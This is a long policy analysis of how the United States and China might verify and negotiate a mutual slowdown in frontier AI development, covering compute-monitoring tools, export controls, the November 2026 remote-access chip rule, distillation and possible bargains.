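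Such a contest could give a first estimate of how likely inspectors are to catch a cheat, which advocates of verification badly need. In the game used earlier, a government that valued a secret lead at 10 would comply if the chance of detection was above about 78%. If contestants tried to cheat 12 separate times and were caught every time, the organisers could be about 95% confident that the chance of detection was at least 78%, because a system that catches 78% of attempts would catch 12 in a row only 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the chance was above 95%, they would need 59 catches in a row. But these figures apply only to cheats as capable as the contestants, and a government could spend years and far more money on a single attempt.

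IFP also wants a pilot data centre in which all parts of the system work together at a reasonable cost, but it doesn't give a price. As a rough comparison, RAND estimates that a trial version of a different facility, a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from foreign spies, would cost $37–50 million.

DARPA would build complete prototypes that let a company prove how it uses its computing power without revealing its secrets. NSF would fund the underlying science. IFP argues that industry won't do this work alone because it is too far from a sellable product. It presents the DARPA programme and the consortium as parallel efforts, since nobody knows which would produce working tools first.

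### Whether China would trust an American tool

Beijing would have good reasons to distrust a device that the Pentagon had designed, and IFP's plan adds another. Under the plan, American intelligence agencies would attack the pilot data centre to find its weaknesses. This is a sensible way to test it, but an agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret if China was going to install the same equipment.

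One answer is to publish the designs, which has worked for some technology of suspicious origin. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed SHA-256, a widely used method of calculating hashes. Cryptographers around the world have examined it for more than twenty years, and nobody has found a practical way to break it. But publication is not always enough. Another American standard, a random number generator called Dual EC, was also public. In 2007, two researchers showed that whoever had chosen its constants could have built in a secret way to predict its output. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done so, and the US standards agency withdrew the generator the next year.

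Parallel development would be safer because neither side would have to rely on the other's design. China has its own hash standard, SM3. If a tap hashed the same data with both SM3 and a US standard, an operator who wanted to substitute false data later would have to defeat both at once. The same idea works for devices, as in the proposal for taps in which each side's processor checks the other's. Parallel development costs more, and the two systems have to agree closely enough that a compliant site doesn't set off constant false alarms.

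Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls "AI safety in parallel" modest and pragmatic. For verification, each government could fund its own prototypes now, without waiting for a treaty or trusting the other. Separate work wouldn't be enough, though, because engineers would eventually have to connect the two systems.

That leaves joint testing, which persuaded the sceptics in 1988. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that the United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. A joint AI test could be fairly cheap. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 100 chips would cost about $3 million, before buildings and staff. The cluster could run an open-weight model that both countries already have,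 so neither would give away a secret one. Each side would bring its own instruments, and a referee would sometimes add a forbidden job to see whether either side detected it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considers whether such work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification may be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on. A test on a small separate cluster would keep all three dangers low, but what engineers learned there about defeating a tap could later help either government to cheat. Publishing the designs could have the same effect.

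Some of the tools might come from industry rather than the military. Companies developed confidential computing for commercial purposes, and Lawfare argues that the approach in the UK AI Security Institute's pilot could be applied at scale today. That may be true for a British regulator testing an American model, but the approach would still depend on one country's chips if the United States and China used it.

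In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the Chinese scholar Dong describes what a convincing tool might look like. Dong wants strict tests before a model's release, then tamper-evident records of what it did that outsiders can check without trusting the developer. Dong also points to cryptographic proofs, though these are still slow for large models. The essay suggests that at least some Chinese experts who dislike relying on promises would accept mathematical proof instead.

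Where a tool comes from therefore seems less important than whether China can build its own version and test both. A DARPA programme that produced secret prototypes would not solve the problem of trust. A programme that published its designs and expected Chinese engineers to attack them would have a better chance, but the Pentagon may not want to run one. CAISI, as a civilian centre, could probably do so more easily.

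### A joint paper by Chinese and Western authors

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and foreign AI scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The paper has twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe, and is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese and American experts can work on this subject together. It begins with lessons from past cooperation and then discusses what US–China verification could and couldn't do.

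They argue that verification would let each country make safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own. The two governments could then cooperate on more cross-border risks.

Their approach first turns broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. A promise that AI will stay under human control, for instance, is too broad for an inspector to test. The examples below are illustrative.

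| Broad goal | A claim that inspectors could check | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay in control of AI** | A named official approved every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP this quarter | Signed approvals, compared with a site's records |
| **Companies test dangerous models** | The model on sale is the one that passed the agreed test | A hash of the weights, taken at the test and again later |
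| **Nobody races in secret** | No declared site ran a training job above 10²⁶ FLOP this year | Network taps and a random sample of reruns |

A narrow claim also protects secrets. For example, an inspector can confirm that two hashes match without seeing the model. But a country can comply with the exact wording of a claim and still defeat its purpose, for instance by having an official approve every request without reading it.

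Shih and colleagues then describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These seem to rely, respectively, on checks by people and institutions, cryptographic and similar proofs, and equipment in and around data centres. They acknowledge that the mechanisms are at very different stages of development. A negotiator could start with oversight, which needs the least new technology, and add the others as they mature.

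They also discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. They want dialogue and mutual learning now, to prepare for more capable AI that "may require more ambitious approaches to managing risk". They write that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry. Their summary doesn't mention pacing or a slowdown, which may have made it easier for people from both countries to sign.

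The paper doesn't commit either government to anything. It matters because several Chinese experts have put their names to a paper about how verification might work, even though Chinese experts in unofficial talks have been wary of inspections. Two of its authors, Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the earlier study of where rivals could cooperate, so the two works are not fully independent. Another author, Lu Chuanying, appears to be the scholar who compared American and Chinese paths to advanced AI in a June report from the Center for International Security and Strategy. If so, the paper is linked to the centre's dialogue with Brookings, which has met 14 times. Each side of that dialogue has published three reports on what it means by common AI terms.

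Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange" and advise technical people to start work even while a political agreement looks unlikely. The Safe AI Forum has shown that the first meeting of such an exchange could happen without either government's involvement, but a joint test of equipment would need the governments' permission.

### Possible Chinese partners

Because China has no single body like CAISI, Washington would have to choose among several partners, or deal with more than one.

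The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's closest equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its appearance a pivotal moment for how China governs frontier AI, but also notes substantial challenges at home. CnAISDA would be a natural host for discussions, but as an association of experts it can't grant access to a company's data centre.

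The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* credits contributors from three Beijing research bodies that work on AI safety: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. The Shanghai AI Lab tests models for extreme risks. These organisations could help design checks on models, but a network tap also requires specialists in chips and optical equipment.

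The government holds the legal power. Lee and Hedlin write that the Cyberspace Administration has recently demanded safety tests, controls on behaviour and ways to trace models. Delo's Slovenian version of their essay, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that the Cyberspace Administration and the planning agency have sent representatives to Chinese AI laboratories to discuss a possible limit on releasing the most advanced models. The two agencies could probably order a company to take part in an experiment, and the research institutes could run it.

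IFP also suggests that the international network of national AI institutes work with China on verification methods, partly because American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in other countries. A third country with such an institute could host the first shared cluster, so neither government would have to admit the other's engineers to a site in its own country.

Huawei is the obvious Chinese partner for the hardware, because it makes AI chips and has its own version of confidential computing. The United States has restricted exports to Huawei since 2019, so American engineers would need their government's permission to share much of the technology with it.

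## Export controls, unequal positions and the terms of a deal

Even a slowdown agreement that is easy to check could fail because one side disliked its terms. The United States is ahead of China in AI, so some limits that treat the two countries alike would keep China behind, and others would let it catch up while American companies waited. Washington also controls exports of the advanced chips China wants, and Americans disagree about whether those controls make a deal more likely.

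### How large the American lead is

IFP's estimated eight-month lead is in the capabilities of the best models, and the tenfold lead is in the computing power developers can use. The lead in producing computing power is larger, at 50 to 100 times, which IFP credits to controls on chipmaking equipment.

China has four ways around its weakness in chip production. Washington has approved some chip sales, smugglers bring in more, foreign factories may be making chips for Chinese front companies, and Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand.

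Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, estimates that the computing installed in the United States will be about six times all the computing available to Chinese firms in 2027 if Washington doesn't tighten its controls. The difference from IFP's figure shows how rough these estimates are.

Even a very large advantage in computing power seems to give a country only a short lead. If each tenfold advantage adds eight months to the lead, a hundredfold advantage would produce a 16-month lead. That fits IFP's view that tighter controls could raise the advantage well above a hundredfold and add "several months". But the advantage could matter more once AI does the research, because a country with ten times the computing power could run about ten times as many AI researchers.

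### What equal limits would do to the gap

Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 1. The table shows where four rules, each the same for both countries, would leave them after five years.

| Rule for both countries | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add nothing** | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| **Grow by 20% a year** | 24.9 | 2.5 | 10 to 1 |
| **Add 1 unit a year** | 15 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 |
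| **Never exceed 10 units** | 10 | Up to 10 | As low as 1 to 1 |

The first two rules would preserve China's disadvantage. Under the last one, the United States could not add any computing power, and China could catch up in five years if its own grew by about 58% a year.

If training runs were capped in size, American developers would reach the cap first, and Chinese developers might match their largest models about eight months later. But the Americans could still carry out ten times as many runs and experiments. A pause in all frontier training would instead preserve the eight-month lead until the pause ended. Negotiators therefore can't avoid the question of who should be ahead by proposing the same rule for everyone.

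### Why Beijing suspects a trap

American officials have given Beijing reason to think they want to preserve the gap between the two countries. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said of advanced chips in a 2022 speech that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* treats that speech as the basis for the broad chip controls that followed.

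Sullivan did not regard this as a refusal to cooperate. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he said he had wanted to "reserve space for cooperation on issues of mutual interest". He believed China was determined to overtake the United States, but that the two countries would have to live alongside each other. Chinese officials could believe him and still suspect that any limit he proposed would protect the American lead.

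Arms control may also sound less reassuring in Beijing than in Washington. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation in Beijing about how Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to start coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart there replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. This is one unnamed person's remark, but it suggests why Soviet precedents may not persuade a Chinese audience. Kimmel similarly warns that China may see plans for a joint pause as a covert way to contain its rise.

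Some Americans also suspect that talks are a trap. Kimmel describes a camp in Washington that thinks long negotiations benefit Beijing by delaying any change to the status quo. If Washington held off on new chip controls during the talks, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up.

### The rule of 16 November

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Existing controls covered chip shipments to China but left rental largely unsettled.

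According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later rents them to such a company.

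The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for training runs, 750 chips would take about 39 days to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for modest projects but not for frontier training at a single site.

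Chinese companies can't avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary, because it also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because Washington considers smuggling through those countries especially likely. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

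Beijing objected the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*).

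China then held back, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing was showing "some patience" while Washington made up its mind, but that China had "many options" and might still act.

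The rule may slow China less than the reaction suggests. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an IFP forecast, made before the rule, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from overseas rental by the end of 2027. Losing a third would turn a tenfold American advantage in computing into a fifteenfold one. If each tenfold increase in that advantage adds eight months to the American lead, the loss would add about six weeks. The effect could be larger, because rental gives Chinese developers access to better chips than they can buy.

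### Leverage or grievance

Supporters of export controls believe the controls give the United States more time. IFP argues that a longer lead would let American companies move chips from automated research to safety work and would strengthen the US position in negotiations. Rhodium Group says that Anthropic and many China hawks go further, arguing that the United States can accept a slowdown only if China is slowed too. On that view, controls could achieve part of what an agreement would, without China's consent.

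Others think resentment over the controls prevents serious talks. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything "other than maybe Taiwan". The rule also strained a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to develop its own industry, whereas sales would keep it dependent on American technology. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument. Dario Amodei takes the opposite view, that selling chips would boost China's chip industry.

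Events since November do not fully support any of these positions. The rule did not stop Xi from welcoming Trump to Shenzhen, and The Straits Times noted that China's account of their meeting left out chip restrictions. The grievance may still discourage Beijing from accepting limits on its own AI development.

The H200 sales are awkward for both Huang and anyone who hopes to trade chips for a slowdown. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes the terms on which Washington agreed in January 2026 to consider sales. An outside laboratory in the United States would test the chips before export, sales to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and the US Treasury would collect 25%.

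By the end of May the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). But in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government was restricting some of the purchases.

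Beijing protests when Washington withholds chips but does not always let Chinese companies buy the chips on offer. Most likely, it wants access now without relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off. More H200s alone would therefore be a weak incentive for Beijing to accept a slowdown.

### An offer backed by a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to encourage a mutual deal. The most obvious way would be to cut off chips.

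The threat cannot replace an acceptable offer. If Beijing would reject permanent second place under any pressure, the deal has to include a way out of second place. The threat is meant to make refusing that deal worse for Beijing than accepting it.

A rough calculation shows how the two work together. Let drawing level with the United States be worth 100 to Beijing and permanent second place 0. Suppose it expects a 40% chance of catching up if there is no deal and no throttling, but only 15% if Washington throttles it. Refusing a deal is then worth 40 or 15. If Beijing believes the threat with probability *c*, refusing is worth

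40 − 25*c*.

If a deal is worth 20 to Beijing, accepting it is better than refusing only when *c*, the probability Beijing assigns to Washington carrying out its threat, is above 80%. If the deal is worth 30, *c* only has to be above 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a more generous offer can succeed with a less credible threat.

The November rule is evidence that Washington will act even when the timing is awkward, which gives Beijing a reason to believe the threat. Commerce formally issued the rule, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the economic talks in which the AI channel developed, so he could in principle both offer the relief and make the threat.

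Other evidence weakens the threat. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of "auctioning access to the highest bidder". A government that makes money from chip sales has a reason not to stop them.

The legal basis for the rule is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. Commerce had also supported a bill to give it authority over that service. Chinese companies may expect a court to overturn the rule.

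China can threaten Washington in return. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in semiconductors and military equipment, and that its export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The current suspension of the minerals ban lasts only until 27 January 2027.

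Beijing also has to believe that Washington would lift the restrictions if China agreed to slow down. Washington imposed the November rule without offering to withdraw it in exchange for anything. If Beijing expects the controls to continue regardless, it has no reason to offer a slowdown in exchange for relief.

**Whether throttling would backfire.** China has been trying to make its own chips for years, and according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" the effort. In its December note, the firm estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than China in 2030 under two American policies.

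| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Sell access through American cloud companies** | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Tighten and enforce controls** | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Tighter controls help the United States whether Chinese chip production grows slowly or quickly. But if the controls themselves caused the fast growth, the right comparison would be between slow growth with sales and fast growth with controls. The ratio is 5 to 1 in both cases, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by 2030. They would probably cause only part of the faster growth, because Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does.

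The threat of enforcing export controls is likely to be strongest soon. Rhodium Group estimates that enforced controls would double the American advantage to 12 to 1 in 2027, before new Chinese factories could make much difference. An administration that wanted to trade relief from the controls for a slowdown would do better to offer it early.

An offer acceptable to China would need to give it a believable route to near parity, such as a common ceiling or more computing power at monitored sites. This would be politically difficult in Washington, where many people support export controls in order to keep the American lead. The bargain makes sense for an American government that fears losing control of AI more than it fears a capable China. In the earlier game, this means placing a low value on leading alone.

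### The dispute over distillation

Distillation copies a model's abilities without stealing its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. IFP says that Chinese companies do this to American models and thereby avoid much of the expensive later training. By one US industry estimate, stopping them could add about seven months to the American lead, compared with the six weeks suggested above for the rental rule.

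MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the dispute has spread. The State Department told American embassies to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, and Chinese authorities told users to remove Anthropic's models, saying the models allowed American surveillance.

A Chinese promise to stop distillation would be valuable to Washington but hard to define, because researchers can have legitimate reasons to ask a model many questions. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A ban on "adversarial" distillation could fail for the same reason.

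This promise might be easier to check than others, because American companies can see the questions sent to their models. However, Chinese researchers often use proxies in other countries, which MacCarthy says the authorities have tolerated. Beijing could offer to close those proxies and would probably want better access to chips in return.

Distillation also complicates a cap on training compute. A Chinese developer could stay below the cap while training its model on the outputs of a much larger American one, because the FLOP count would not include the compute used to train the larger model. Washington would be unlikely to sign a training cap without terms on distillation.

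### Open models and other countries

The United States and China can't slow down developers in other countries, and open-weight models make it easier for those developers to catch up. A company in a third country can download a published model and improve it for far less than training one from scratch would cost. If the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would start from the best open model available that day, and neither government could recall it.

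Publishing models also brings China influence. The summary of *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving the weights away and then selling the technology around them. American companies use Chinese open models too. MacCarthy cites an estimate that these models account for more than a third of business use through OpenRouter, a service offering many developers' models. If publishing were banned, Beijing would therefore lose customers abroad and some American firms would face higher costs.

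Beijing may be ready to accept part of that burden. By July 2026 it was moving towards keeping China's most capable models closed, apparently because it feared the United States could use them to attack Chinese networks. Limits on publishing the most dangerous models could be easier to agree on than limits on training them, because each side would be protecting itself.

Third countries matter for hardware as well, because an agreement covering only American and Chinese territory would leave out the data centres that both countries' developers use abroad. Host governments could provide some of the evidence inspectors need to trace chips. Malaysia, for example, plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

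Washington has been organising some of these countries without China. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA (2026) reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, when asked about the declaration, said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The group could help enforce a US–China deal by refusing chips to developers who ignored it. But China would also have to promise not to export its own chips to those developers, and it might not want to help a group that excludes it.

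### What the two sides could exchange

Washington could offer chips in exchange for monitoring. The November rule lets the Commerce Department license large rentals to Chinese companies, so it could approve those that let inspectors check what they run. Rental suits Washington because access can be cut off, whereas a chip can't be retrieved once it is sold. Beijing would dislike rental for the same reason. Chinese concern about tracking features in Nvidia's hardware has already caused friction over the H200.

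**Staged limits** would let each side stop if the other cheated. The minerals suspension is a useful model because China has paused its ban for short periods and kept the power to restore it. Washington could suspend the rental rule for two months at a time while both countries declared their largest data centres, then move on to limits. However, frequent deadlines would also make it easier for unrelated disputes to end the arrangement. The trade truce, for example, expires on 10 January 2027, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that Washington was planning a new 20% tariff on China.

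**Different caps** for the two countries would deal most directly with China's position. In the earlier example, if American computing grew by 10% a year and Chinese computing by 50%, the ratio would fall from 10 to 1 to about 2 to 1 in five years. The Washington Naval Treaty shows the danger of leaving the ratio there. It allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five American tons, and Japanese resentment of that ratio contributed to Japan's withdrawal from the treaty.

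Shared safety research would be the easiest to arrange and might help build a working relationship. But it would not change China's second-place position, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a limit in return for it.

| Exchange | The US gains | The US fears | China gains | China fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips for monitoring** | A view of Chinese training and the power to cut it off | Strengthening a rival | More and better computing | Dependence and spying |
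| **Staged limits** | A chance to test compliance cheaply | China using the time to catch up | Early relief from controls | The US restoring controls later |
| **Different caps** | A limit that China might accept | Losing its lead | A route towards parity | A ceiling just short of parity |
| **Shared safety research** | Safer Chinese models | Leaking useful methods | American safety methods | Little benefit for its position |

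The most promising package would probably combine the first two, with monitored rental in short, renewable stages. It would also have to count Chinese-made chips. Otherwise, Beijing could rent American computing for permitted work and use its own chips for prohibited work.

### Who could block a deal

Congress could prevent a president from offering China relief from chip export controls, or from delivering relief already promised. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block licences for advanced chips, and would require the government to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would extend controls on chipmaking equipment across China, and Congress may include it in the annual defence bill.

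The political climate favours such bills. Democrats won the November midterms, and senior members of both parties criticised Nvidia after Huang testified on 1 December. The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026) reports that the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted under oath that some chips had been diverted to China. The Republican Brian Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to national security.

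Chinese scholars follow these divisions closely. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" were driving American policy. If Beijing shares that view, it will doubt that any one American department can keep a promise.

China has competing interests too, though they are harder to see. A deal that brought in American chips would help its AI companies but could take customers from its chipmakers. Shares in Chinese AI developers fell the day after the rental rule came out, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9% as investors expected more demand for domestic chips. Alibaba and ByteDance suggested changes to the conditions Washington planned for the H200 sales, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer.

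Xi could overrule any of these companies, but he has his own reasons for caution. He faces a party leadership congress in 2027, and a purge has reached the Politburo. Stable relations with Washington would help him, but an agreement that seemed to accept second place for China could embarrass him.

The current relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a limit meant to last through the following decade would need support from Americans who want to undo much of what he has agreed to.
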